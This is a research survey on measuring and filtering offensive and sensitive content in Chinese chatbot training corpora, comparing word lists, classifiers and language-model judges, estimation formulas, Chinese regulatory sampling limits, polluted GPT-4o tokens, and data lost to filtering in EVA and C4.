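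By 2026 the losses were smaller but had not disappeared. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on pairs of texts that differed only in the visible form of some characters. The altered characters raised the models' miss rate on harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and their false alarm rate on harmless texts by 4.7 points. Two annotators identified 99% of the original characters without any context, but people found the labels harder. Before discussion, two annotators agreed on the four categories with a kappa of only 0.33, so some of what counts as model error may be a matter of opinion.

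Programs produced the altered text in all three experiments, and real writers may be more inventive or more consistent. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 500 offensive posts from the platform RedNote whose writers had disguised words by sound. They found that prompts built around pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, recovered much of the accuracy that detectors had lost. The 2024 experiment with sound-alikes had concluded that pinyin was unhelpful, although in its own results GPT-4o improved slightly, from 0.73 to 0.74, when it was given pinyin alongside the Chinese text.

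A word list can also match by sound. Ma and colleagues link characters with the same or similar pronunciation and look for any string that sounds like a listed word. This finds many disguised words, but it also matches 干净 ("clean") to 杠精, an insulting word for someone who argues about everything. Single-character entries again cause the most false matches, because every character with that sound matches.

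To remove the false hits, their method puts the listed word into the sentence and asks a language model which version is more probable:

$$D=\log P(\text{original sentence})-\log P(\text{sentence with the listed word})$$

If *D* is negative, the sentence makes more sense with the listed word, and the program treats the original word as a disguise for it. "The room is very clean" is far more probable than "the room is very troll", so the program drops that hit. Ma and colleagues report F1 scores up to 71% higher than the best competing method. However, much of their test material came from the 2024 set of computer-generated sound-alikes, which are the kind of disguise the method is designed to detect.

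### Classifiers and language models as judges

An alternative to a word list is a program that judges the whole text. COLD's BERT-based classifier reached 85% recall, 79% specificity and 72% precision on the COLD test set, far better than the word list on every measure. But it correctly classified only 38% of the comments that argue against prejudice. Those comments make up a fifth of the inoffensive ones and caused about 60% of its false alarms. Deng and colleagues noticed that many of them first acknowledge a prejudice and then reject it, for example by saying that women often face discrimination at work but that this is wrong. The classifier seemed to react to the first half, because it had learned to associate certain subjects with offence, much as a word list does.

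Baidu's commercial filter had the opposite fault, leaving 90% of the inoffensive comments alone but finding only 22% of the offensive ones. Its accuracy was still higher than the word list's, at 63% compared with 54%. Baidu built the filter to detect pornography, terrorism and political content as well as abuse, so COLD tests only part of its purpose.

Classifiers also tend to lose accuracy on material unlike their training data. Deng and colleagues trained one on 59,000 English comments that they had put through machine translation. It was right 91% of the time on translated comments and 60% of the time on COLD. COLD's own classifier later ran into the same trouble on Weibo, when Zhang and colleagues tried it on 2,255 hand-labelled posts about games. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive others out of a discussion. The table sets their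 results beside those on COLD:

| Method | Test texts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000-word list | COLD | 63% | 44% |
| Baidu's filter | COLD | 22% | 59% |
| COLD's classifier | COLD | 85% | 72% |
| COLD's classifier | Weibo game posts | 20% | 81% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Weibo game posts | 12% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | Weibo game posts | 40% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | Weibo game posts | 72% | 79% |
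| DeepSeek-V3 | Weibo game posts | 80% | 84% |

COLD's classifier was still 91% accurate on the game posts, because most posts were inoffensive and it did not flag them, but it missed four out of five toxic ones. A researcher who assumed the 85% recall reported in the original paper would have badly underestimated toxicity in this community.

DeepSeek-V3 did much better, with a prompt that defined toxicity and included five examples. Zhang and colleagues seem to have chosen that prompt by its score on the same labelled posts, so the 80% may be slightly too high. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are both fairly old models, and current ones may do better. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o's recall was far below that of a smaller, cheaper model from the same family, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 flagged so many posts that only 9% of its flags were correct. To interpret a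 language model's judgements, readers therefore need to know which model and prompt were used and how they performed on texts like the ones being judged.

The prompt can affect results as much as the choice of model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o found 73% of the disguised toxic sentences when the instructions were in Chinese and 44% when they were in English. In an early version of this approach, Deng and colleagues had BERT fill in the answer to a question about whether a comment was offensive. Its accuracy also varied, from 44% to 59%, depending on which pair of Chinese words stood for yes and no.

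Training a judge on a few examples can make it worse. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini further training on ten disguised sentences. Its recall on the three kinds of disguise they tested rose to at least 95%, but false alarms on harmless text rose from 2.7% to 30.6%. For example, the retrained model called a harmless message with emoji toxic. The message admired someone who runs five kilometres a day and joked that the writer's own legs would break. People who checked the model's explanations found that it had misread 43% to 74% of the disguised sentences, depending on the type of disguise. It had mostly learned to flag odd writing. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead of retraining raised recall to between 87% and 92%, and false alarms only to 4.0%.

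Written rules may be a safer way to help a model judge text. Liu and colleagues supply their annotators' rules along with each text, and report that small models trained with these rules perform about as well as leading large ones. Their test is less convincing for harmless text. The five kinds of violation come from a social platform's records, but the "non-violation" texts are answers from a dataset for training assistants. A detector could tell the two apart by style alone, so a good score on the harmless texts does not show that it would avoid flagging ordinary Weibo posts.

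### What lists still do well

A word list has practical advantages that don't depend on its accuracy. It needs no labelled examples or special hardware to run, and matching time grows only in proportion to the amount of text. That matters for a corpus of 79 million conversations, each of which a language model would have to process in full. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) lists high running costs, invented results and sensitivity to the wording of prompts as drawbacks of using language models as judges.

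Word lists are also transparent. Each hit can be traced to an entry, so a critic who doubts a total can look up which words produced it and remove the bad ones. The results are repeatable too, because the same list and matching rule always give the same count on the same text. A commercial model can change or disappear, as Wang and colleagues warn about their comparison of 12 models. Zhang and colleagues ran their model judges at a temperature of 1, so a second run might label some posts differently.

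A word list is easy to improve because people can see which entry produced each hit. Suppose an entry produces 400 hits in a corpus and a reader checks 50 of them at random. If only 5 are offensive, the entry's precision is about 10%, with a plausible range of 3% to 22%, and it should probably be removed or replaced with longer phrases. It makes sense to check the most frequent entries first because they contribute most to the total. The final test needs new texts, since a list will seem more accurate than it is on the examples used to develop it.

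Recall takes more work to measure, because readers have to find the offensive texts that the list missed. With COLD's 2,107 offensive comments, the margin of error around a recall of 63% is about 2 percentage points, but with 100 it would be nearly 10. If 2% of replies are offensive, readers would have to label about 5,000 random replies to find 100 offensive ones. Researchers can save labour by searching for likely insults, as Deng and colleagues did, but the sample then no longer has the same mix of texts as the corpus. A compromise that takes less labelling is to label a random sample of flagged texts and a larger random sample of unflagged ones, and then weight each group by its true size. The estimates then reflect the corpus, though a few insults among the unflagged texts can still change the estimated recall a great deal.

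## Estimating how much of a corpus is offensive or sensitive

A program can quickly count the texts in a corpus that a word list flags. It is harder to estimate from that count how much of the corpus is offensive or sensitive, because the estimate depends on what counts as one text and how often the list misclassifies texts.

### Utterances, dialogues and documents

A longer text is more likely to contain a listed item. Suppose a list flags 5% of the utterances in a corpus, and flags occur independently. The share of *n*-turn dialogues with at least one flagged utterance is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10% for two turns and 19% for four. A developer using the same list could therefore report 5%, 10% or 19%, depending on whether they count single utterances, two-turn dialogues or four-turn dialogues.

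Real utterances are not independent, since one insult often provokes another. If 5% of utterances contain a listed word, the share of four-turn dialogues containing one could range from 5%, if every turn in those dialogues is flagged, to 20%, if no dialogue has more than one flagged turn. Counting utterances and dialogues separately removes the need to estimate one share from the other and adds little computing time.

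Many published figures cover only one unit, such as dialogues or single comments, and give no error rates. To build *MDIA*, a collection of Reddit exchanges in 46 languages, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) chose 100 toxic English phrases, translated them with Google's translator, and deleted every comment that contained one. This removed 22.5% of the dialogues, each a comment with one reply. If comments and replies were flagged independently at the same rate, about 12% of single comments would have contained a listed phrase. Zhang and colleagues write that human readers found the filter effective, but they give no recall or specificity. The 22.5% could therefore include many harmless dialogues, especially where a rude English phrase became an ordinary one in translation.

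Recall and specificity also depend on whether the unit is a single utterance or a whole dialogue. A list that wrongly flags 5% of harmless utterances will wrongly flag about 19% of harmless four-turn dialogues, so its specificity drops from 95% to 81%. Its recall may rise, because a false match in one turn can flag a dialogue whose real insult the list missed. Error rates measured on single comments therefore can't be used to correct the share of dialogues flagged.

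### Correcting for the list's mistakes

A flagged share mixes correct flags with false ones. The list flags a fraction of the offensive texts equal to its recall, and a fraction of the inoffensive texts equal to 1 − specificity:

$$\text{flagged share}=\text{recall}\times\text{true share}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true share})$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

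Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction can be unreliable when a list barely separates offensive texts from other texts. The 14,000-word list that Deng and colleagues tested on COLD had a recall of 63% and a specificity of 48%, so it would flag 52% of a corpus with no offensive texts and 63% of a corpus with only offensive texts. Because these shares are only 11 points apart, each extra point in the flagged share adds about nine points to the estimate. A flagged share of 56% implies that 36% of the texts are offensive, and a flagged share of 60% implies 73%.

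With a list this weak, even rounding the flagged share changes the estimate. The list flagged 56.4% of the COLD test comments, and with that figure the formula gives the true offensive share, 40%. Rounding to 56% gives the 36% above. Uncertainty about specificity has a larger effect. At a flagged share of 56%, a specificity of 46% implies that 22% of the texts are offensive, while a specificity of 50% implies 46%. A larger corpus doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the list.

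These error rates only illustrate the method. They shouldn't be used to estimate how much of the STC corpus is offensive, even though the formula would turn its 60% flagged share into 73%. The 60% comes from the 2020 study, which used a different list on post-and-reply pairs, whereas these error rates come from single comments on contentious subjects.

A more selective list gives more stable estimates. With a recall of 60% and a specificity of 99%, a flagged share of 3% implies a true share of 3.4%, and 4% implies 5.1%. But when offensive texts are rare, a small error in specificity still changes the estimate substantially. If the specificity were 98%, the same 3% would imply a true share of 1.7%, and at 97% it would imply none. Researchers should therefore measure the false alarm rate especially carefully for an ordinary chat corpus. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage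 point takes about 1,500 inoffensive texts.

The formula estimates how much of a corpus has the property that readers labelled. To estimate how much is sensitive in the Chinese sense, a researcher needs recall and specificity measured against labels for each regulated subject, such as drugs or gambling, rather than for offence.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged texts

Researchers can avoid borrowed error rates by labelling samples of flagged and unflagged texts from the corpus itself and weighting them by group size, as when testing a list. Suppose a list flags 3% of a million utterances, and readers label 2,500 of them:

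| Group | Share of corpus | Labelled | Offensive | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3% | 500 | 200 (40%) | 1.2% |
| Unflagged | 97% | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 0.97% |

An estimated 2.2% of utterances are offensive, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. Labelling 2,500 utterances drawn from the whole corpus would have given a margin of about 0.6 points. From the same labels, the researchers can estimate the word list's recall (about 55%) and specificity (about 98%), and use both to correct the list's counts on similar texts.

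Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, because each offensive utterance that readers find there represents 485 in the corpus, compared with 60 in the flagged group. If readers had found 10 offensive utterances there instead of 20, the estimate would have dropped to 1.7%.

### China's limits for training data

Companies in China make estimates of this kind as part of releasing a chatbot to the public. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024, TC260-003), a technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the assessment that a company submits when it files a service with the authorities. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025, GB/T 45654-2025), followed and has been in force since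 1 November 2025. The prefix GB/T marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it also supports the filing process.

Both texts list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, false information, and a single entry for violence, obscenity and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, region, gender or health. Another twelve cover commercial violations and harm to other people's rights, such as their reputation or privacy. The texts define illegal and unhealthy information by these 29 risks. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

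A company should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering the first 17 risks and update it every week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company can choose the other 7,500 freely. Violence, obscenity and pornography share a single minimum of 200. Swearing has no category of its own, so a library could meet every minimum with very few swear words.

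The company then checks samples against these limits:

| What the company checks | Sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random, size not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by keyword, classifier or similar tool | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
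| Model outputs, by hand | Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Model outputs, by keyword or classifier | Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |

A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. To meet the 2025 standard, companies must also filter all their training data before use, by keywords, classifiers, human checks or other methods.

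In 2024 TC260 required the 96% and 98% pass rates but only recommended the size of the keyword library. In the 2025 standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation kept the 5% limit and the 90% pass rate for outputs in the main text, and moved the library and the pass rates for training data to an appendix marked "for reference". But the training-data pass rates also appear in the main text of a companion standard issued the same day, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). The companion standard also requires a separate keyword library for each language and, for text, a library of ambiguous expressions. The library of ambiguous expressions could help with words like "drugs", which appear in both warnings and insults.

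### What a pass shows

The hand check is a fairly precise test of whether more than about 4% of the items in a corpus contain a listed risk. The corpus passes if reviewers find a listed risk in no more than 160 of 4,000 sampled items. If the true share is 3%, the corpus will almost certainly pass, and if it is 5%, it will pass only about once in 500 attempts. This assumes that the sample is random and the reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss a third of the items that contain a listed risk, a corpus in which they find 4% contains 6%.

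A corpus that passes can still contain a lot of bad material. In a corpus the size of LCCC-large, with 12 million dialogues, 4% would be 480,000 dialogues. The sample can also miss rare content entirely. If one dialogue in 10,000 incites violence, a sample of 4,000 has about a 67% chance of containing no such dialogues, although the corpus would hold 1,200 of them.

None of the three texts defines an "item", so the result again depends on the unit counted. If 4% of utterances contain a listed risk, a company that counts utterances just passes. If it counts four-turn dialogues instead, and the flags are independent, 15% of its items contain a risk and the same corpus fails by a wide margin. To pass by that count, the corpus could have a listed risk in only about 1% of utterances.

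The keyword check is easier to misread. None of the texts requires separate keyword libraries for cleaning and testing, so a company may use the same one for both, as with the 2020 blacklist. It will then score 100%, however much the library misses. If the company uses an independent list, the meaning of a 98% score depends on that list's errors. If the list raises no false alarms and catches half of the bad items, a flagged share of 2% means that 4% of the items are bad, which would match the limit for the hand check. If it catches only a quarter, 8% are bad. The standards don't explain why the two pass rates differ.

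The source check is the loosest because it has no set sample size. If a company checks 100 items from a source where 8% are bad, it has about an 18% chance of finding five or fewer bad items and accepting the source.

Under the 2024 document, a company may do the assessment itself, as long as three responsible people sign the report. The company may also acknowledge in the report that it misses some requirements, if it gives reasons and a plan. A pass is therefore evidence about a particular sample, judged by the company or by an assessor it chose.

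It is also evidence about regulated content rather than rude language. The 31 risks do not include the emoji, dialect words and personal names on the 2020 blacklist, so a large flagged share on that list would not show that a corpus breaks the rules. A corpus full of ordinary swearing might pass. The 90% rate for outputs also needs careful interpretation, because the test questions have to cover all 31 risks. A model that fails 8% of those questions would probably fail much less often in everyday conversation.

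### Reading a corpus from a model's vocabulary

All of these methods require access to the corpus. OpenAI does not publish its models' training data, but it does publish their vocabularies. In their August 2025 study of polluted tokens, Zhang and colleagues tried to use GPT-4o's vocabulary to estimate how much gambling and pornographic text the model's Chinese training data contained.

Their method relies on byte-pair encoding, the merging process by which a program builds a vocabulary. The program starts with single bytes (a Chinese character usually takes three) and joins pieces that often appear together until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If gambling advertisements repeat the phrase 天天中彩票, roughly "win the lottery every day", often enough, the program might first build 彩票 ("lottery") and 天天 ("every day"), and later join the whole phrase. Chinese has no spaces to stop such merges,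 so a much-repeated slogan can become one token, as this one did in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The program numbers the tokens in the order it creates them, so a low number usually means a frequent piece of text.

Literal meaning is a poor guide to where a phrase comes from. 青青草 means "green grass", but it is also the name of a well-known pornographic app. Twelve native speakers therefore labeled the tokens with the help of Google. When in doubt, they were to label a token as gambling or adult content if at least three of the first five search results were of that kind. They found 773 polluted tokens, 46.6% of GPT-4o's roughly 1,660 long Chinese tokens.

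The 46.6% is a share of the long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, not of the Chinese training text. It counts each long token once, however often it occurs, and leaves out the one- and two-character tokens that make up much of ordinary Chinese. Advertisements also produce long tokens unusually easily, because they repeat the same wording exactly, while people phrase most things in many different ways. The share also depends on how many long Chinese tokens a vocabulary has. Meta's Llama 3 has only about 100, so six polluted tokens give it a share of 5.8%, while 118 in the multilingual model BLOOM make up 1.7%.

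### From a token's rank to its share of the text

To extend their estimate from the vocabulary to the corpus, the team needed to know how often each token occurred. They started from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency in a large body of text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

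The team built vocabularies from open text collections, where they could count every token, and plotted each token's frequency against its number, both on logarithmic scales. The points formed a broad band, so they fitted three lines by quantile regression, which places a line so that a chosen share of the points lies below it. The middle line has half the points below it, and the outer lines leave out only the most extreme tokens. Each line corresponds to a formula for the frequency *F* of token number *i*:

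$$F(i)=e^{a}\,i^{\,b}$$

Here *a* and *b* come from the fit, and *b* is negative. If *b* were −1, the 200,000th most frequent token would be half as frequent as the 100,000th.

The share of Chinese text belonging to a category is then the sum of frequency times length for the tokens in that category, divided by the same sum for all Chinese tokens. This share is measured in bytes, which adds another unit. The unit matters for pages like one from mC4, an open multilingual web collection. The page is mostly ordinary news, but gambling phrases fill its beginning and end, and the name of one lottery game appears 67 times. Counting by pages would treat the whole page as polluted, while counting by bytes would include only part of it.

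The team's best-known estimate concerns the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. From that number, they estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese training data. They then found web pages containing the name in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and measured what share of the text on those pages the name made up. They divided the first figure by the second to estimate that such pages made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data, which implies that the name accounts for about 0.017% of the text on them. If the pages in OpenAI's data repeated the name twice as often as the pages in Common Crawl, the estimate would halve.

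To check the estimate, the team mixed such pages into the Pile, an open text collection, at a share of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and three of its fragments also landed near their original positions. Higher and lower shares matched clearly less well. The test shows that 0.5% is plausible, but it doesn't establish which total that percentage refers to. The team reproduced the token using 0.5% of a mostly English collection, but they describe the result as 0.5% of the Chinese data alone.

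Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". That comparison looks like a mistake. The token numbers, 185,946 and 188,633, differ by only 1.4%, so the fitted line should give the two tokens almost the same frequency. The formula for shares also multiplies frequency by length, and the name is 2.5 times as long as the greeting, at five characters to two. The name therefore probably takes up about 2.6 times as much text without occurring much more often. It would still be striking for an actress's name to occur as often as a common greeting.

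### How far the method can be trusted

The most useful check is on mC4, because the team could compare their estimate with the text itself. They estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese text was polluted, but counting the verified tokens gave 2.14%. The estimate was almost half too high, though it was the right order of magnitude. Estimates for individual categories, such as gambling or adult content, were less reliable.

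They also tested whether lines fitted on one open collection worked on another, after adding some Chinese web pages to each. For three of the four collections, at least 96% of the tokens had frequencies within the outer lines fitted on another collection. For the fourth, Dolma, the figure was 60% to 69%. The test is lenient because the outer lines are meant to enclose nearly all the tokens. It also can't show whether OpenAI's data resemble the first three collections or Dolma.

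The definition of pollution is also broad, covering anything "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" by the standards of mainstream Chinese. For vocabularies other than GPT-4o's, the team mostly used a language model trained on their own labels, and some of its choices are hard to defend. The model classed "sex life" and "play games" as polluted in DeepSeek's vocabulary, and the only polluted token it found in Google's Gemma means roughly "'s game". For measuring gambling and pornography, the counts for those categories are therefore more suitable than the total.

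The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI built the vocabulary from the same text it used to train the model. Developers often build a vocabulary from a sample, as DeepSeek did with 24 gigabytes of text and BLOOM's developers did with a subset of their corpus. OpenAI could have built GPT-4o's vocabulary from raw web pages and then cleaned the pages before training the model. It also reused the vocabulary for later models up to at least GPT-5, so the 773 tokens can't be used to tell what text OpenAI added or removed for those models.

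### What models do with the polluted tokens

The team asked several OpenAI models to explain and repeat the polluted tokens. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations, and a program checked whether each repetition matched the token exactly.

| Model | Explained: ordinary tokens | Explained: polluted tokens | Repeated: ordinary tokens | Repeated: polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
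| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of these phrases correctly, while the newer models often answered with nonsense or unrelated text. GPT-4 Turbo's older vocabulary doesn't include the phrases as single tokens, so the model processes each one as several shorter tokens. This suggests that the newer models have trouble with the phrases because of how their vocabulary represents them.

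Two possible explanations lead to opposite conclusions about how common the phrases were in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they were common in the first stage of training, where they appeared in long runs of similar phrases, and almost absent from later stages. The model would then have learned to follow one gambling slogan with another but not what either means. Alternatively, OpenAI may have removed most of these pages before training, so that the model rarely saw the tokens. Other researchers have found that tokens a model has hardly seen in training can cause similarly strange behaviour.

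The team observed that the models tend to respond to a polluted token with other, related ones. This fits the team's own explanation better, since a model not trained on the phrases would have no basis for connecting them. However, the only direct evidence they have for such runs of phrases is the single news page from mC4.

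## Removing flagged dialogues and what is lost with them

After a list or classifier flags part of a corpus, the developer must decide how much text to delete around each hit. Deleting only the listed word keeps the most text, but the insult may remain. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) includes an exchange in which one speaker swears and calls someone ugly, and the other answers "So are you!" Deleting the swear word would leave both insults in the dialogue.

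Deleting a whole utterance removes the offensive wording but can leave a gap in the conversation. Suppose Ann invites Bo to dinner, Bo swears and says the boss is keeping everyone late, Ann says "Poor you, shall we save you some food?", and Bo says yes. If a program deletes Bo's first message and closes the gap, Ann's sympathy directly follows her own invitation, and the model learns that as a normal exchange. If the program splits the dialogue at the gap instead, it keeps the last two messages as a pair but loses the invitation.

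Deleting the whole dialogue avoids joining messages that were not originally adjacent, but it discards all the dialogue's clean messages. Longer dialogues are more likely to contain a listed word, so deletion also leaves a corpus with a larger share of short ones.

A developer can also delete everything written by certain authors. Xu and colleagues tried this with people who had more than 12% of their posts flagged by a classifier. This can remove insults that the classifier missed, but up to 88% of a removed author's posts may be harmless.

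### Rude posts with polite replies

A model trained only to predict replies does not learn to write the posts they answer. A developer can therefore keep a rude post if the reply is clean, which gives the model examples of calm responses to rudeness. When Microsoft's developers cleaned the data for DialoGPT, they checked only the replies against their word list. Xu and colleagues instead dropped an example if either the reply or the conversation before it triggered their classifier.

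Xu and colleagues also explain the drawback of removing flagged dialogues. Chatbots often copy from the message they are answering, and a model trained without abusive messages hasn't learned a better way to respond to them. Users send plenty of abuse, and the paper cites a 2015 study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person. Xu and colleagues' solution was to keep the rude post and replace the human reply with a change of subject. For example, the new reply to "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party shops.

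Keeping rude posts is riskier when the model also learns to write them. In *PANGU-BOT*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2022) trained Huawei's Chinese chatbot PanGu-Bot to predict the earlier turns of a dialogue as well as the reply, so an insult in a post counted in the loss like any other text. Base models that learn from whole documents are also trained to predict any insults in them.

### How EVA, EVA2.0 and PanGu-Bot used their lists

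Several of the people who built LCCC later built EVA, a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters. *EVA* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2021) describes a manually built word list with the same five classes as the LCCC blacklist, from dirty words and dialect to emoji and advertising words. The EVA list's special topics include the names of rare viruses and chemical compounds. If a listed word appeared anywhere in a dialogue, the whole dialogue was removed.

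For the next version of EVA, described in *EVA2.0*, Gu, Wen and colleagues (2022) removed only the flagged utterance, using a blacklist they describe as one of "illegal and vulgar words". In a separate step, they cut emoji, web addresses and personal names out of messages. A smiley or a name therefore no longer caused a whole conversation to be removed. This may matter more than the change from removing dialogues to removing utterances, because EVA's dialogues average only 2.1 utterances, so most are pairs, and a pair that loses one message is no longer a dialogue. Gu and colleagues do not say how their program handled gaps in longer conversations.

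PanGu-Bot's developers also removed utterances that matched a blacklist, in their case one meant to catch toxic language.

| System | What one listed word removed | Dialogues in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| LCCC-large | Whole dialogue | 12 million |
| EVA | Whole dialogue | 1.4 billion |
| EVA2.0 | Utterance | 0.4 billion |
| PanGu-Bot | Utterance | 44 million |

PanGu-Bot's training data included the STC corpus. In their table, Mi and colleagues list its size after cleaning as 4.4 million dialogues, the same as before, although the 2020 blacklist had flagged 60% of those dialogues. Either PanGu-Bot's list was far narrower, or the sizes in the table are from before the cleaning. The second explanation would also explain why the utterance counts in the table add up to about 158 million, while the total in the paper's text is 100 million.

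### Better replies from less data

EVA2.0's corpus is less than a third the size of EVA's, and word filtering was only one of the changes. Gu and colleagues also allowed at most 1,000 replies to any one post, dropped dialogues that scored poorly for relevance and fluency, and added film subtitles, dialogue from novels, and questions and answers. The average relevance score rose from 55.2 to 93.8, but a rise was certain because they had used the same score to choose which dialogues to keep.

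The models' replies are a better test. On single posts, EVA2.0 scored 17.0 and EVA scored 13.1 on F1, which here measures the overlap between a model's reply and the human one. A version of EVA2.0 with about a ninth of EVA's parameters scored 16.2. Three volunteers judged 76% of EVA2.0's replies sensible and 68% of EVA's.

Different decoding methods could explain the whole F1 gap between EVA and EVA2.0. EVA used top-p sampling, while EVA2.0 combined sampling with beam search and penalties for short or repetitive replies. When Gu and colleagues used sampling alone with EVA2.0, its F1 fell to 12.2, below EVA's. But F1 is a crude measure, because a good reply may share few words with the one a person wrote.

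Mi and colleagues compared the two models using the same decoding settings. In conversations with people, judges found 87% of EVA2.0's replies sensible, against 57% of EVA's. This is fairly good evidence that EVA2.0 gives better replies, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from cleaner data, because the model's design and the sources of its dialogues had also changed.

None of the scores in the EVA2.0 paper concerns offensiveness. Gu and colleagues mention safety only as a remaining problem, with an example in which the chatbot says it prefers male doctors. Mi and colleagues did ask judges to mark replies that were harmful, offensive or controversial:

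| Model | Unsafe replies when talking to itself | Unsafe replies when talking to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 model trained on LCCC-large | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| EVA | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| EVA2.0 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| PanGu-Bot, 350 million parameters | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PanGu-Bot, 2.6 billion parameters | 0.7% | 0.4% |

EVA2.0 did better than EVA in both settings, but the samples were small. Each model gave at least five replies in each of 80 conversations with people. If each gave 400 replies in total, the gap between 1.4% and 1.1% is about one reply. The gap in the self-chats is about nine replies out of at most 300, which is harder to attribute to chance.

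Mi and colleagues also wrote prompts to provoke the models, such as declarations of hatred for a named group. Every model often failed, but EVA2.0 had the lowest share of unsafe replies among those relevant to the prompt. Both EVA teams had filtered with word lists, so these results can't isolate the effect of a list. Still, EVA was not the safer of the two, even though its team had used a broader list and deleted whole dialogues.

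### Pages that C4 lost to a single word

The best-documented loss from filtering by word list is in English web pages. Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and used it to train language models such as T5. Among other cleaning steps, they dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed.

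Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 with and without this step:

| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All steps except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All steps | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. As with dialogues, the rule removed long texts at a higher rate than short ones.

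Only a minority of the removed pages were pornographic. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups contained pages about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics.

The losses also fell unevenly on different kinds of English. A program estimated the most likely dialect of each page, and the list had removed these shares:

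| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The exact shares are uncertain because the program was trained to identify dialects using tweets and US census data, and web pages are written differently. It may have labeled some pages as African American English only because their wording was informal. But the gap is so large that it would take a great many such errors to produce it.

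However, the word list was not the main reason African American English was scarce in C4. After cleaning, 0.07% of pages were in that dialect. If the list removed 42% of the dialect's pages, their share before that step was only about 0.11%. The web snapshot may have contained few such pages, or other steps may have removed them, such as the filter that kept only pages a program was at least 99% certain were in English.

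Dodge and colleagues found that, among 22 groups of identity terms, the word list was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation. In a small sample of removed pages that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages in the sample were offensive or sexual, so the list found much of what its users wanted to exclude.

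### The same word in abuse, advice and self-description

As in the COLD comments, the same words appear in both abuse and ordinary discussion. The word "sex", which is on C4's list, appears on pornographic pages, in advice on contraception and in laws against discrimination. Slurs appear in attacks, in victims' accounts of attacks, and in the speech of people who have reclaimed the word. Dodge and colleagues note that a reclaimed slur is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A word list can't distinguish between speakers, and C4's rule removed any page that contained a listed word even once.

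Deleting smaller units of text loses less, but the loss is still uneven across groups. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took sentences that named a person with a Wikipedia page from 2024 web pages, applied the same list to each sentence, and counted the mentions that would be lost. The list removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. Among people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 1.6% of mentions of men and 3.0% of mentions of women. When the researchers pooled the results of two word lists and three classifiers, the Western women whose mentions were removed most often were pornographic actors, so some of the gap between women and men may come from pornographic text.

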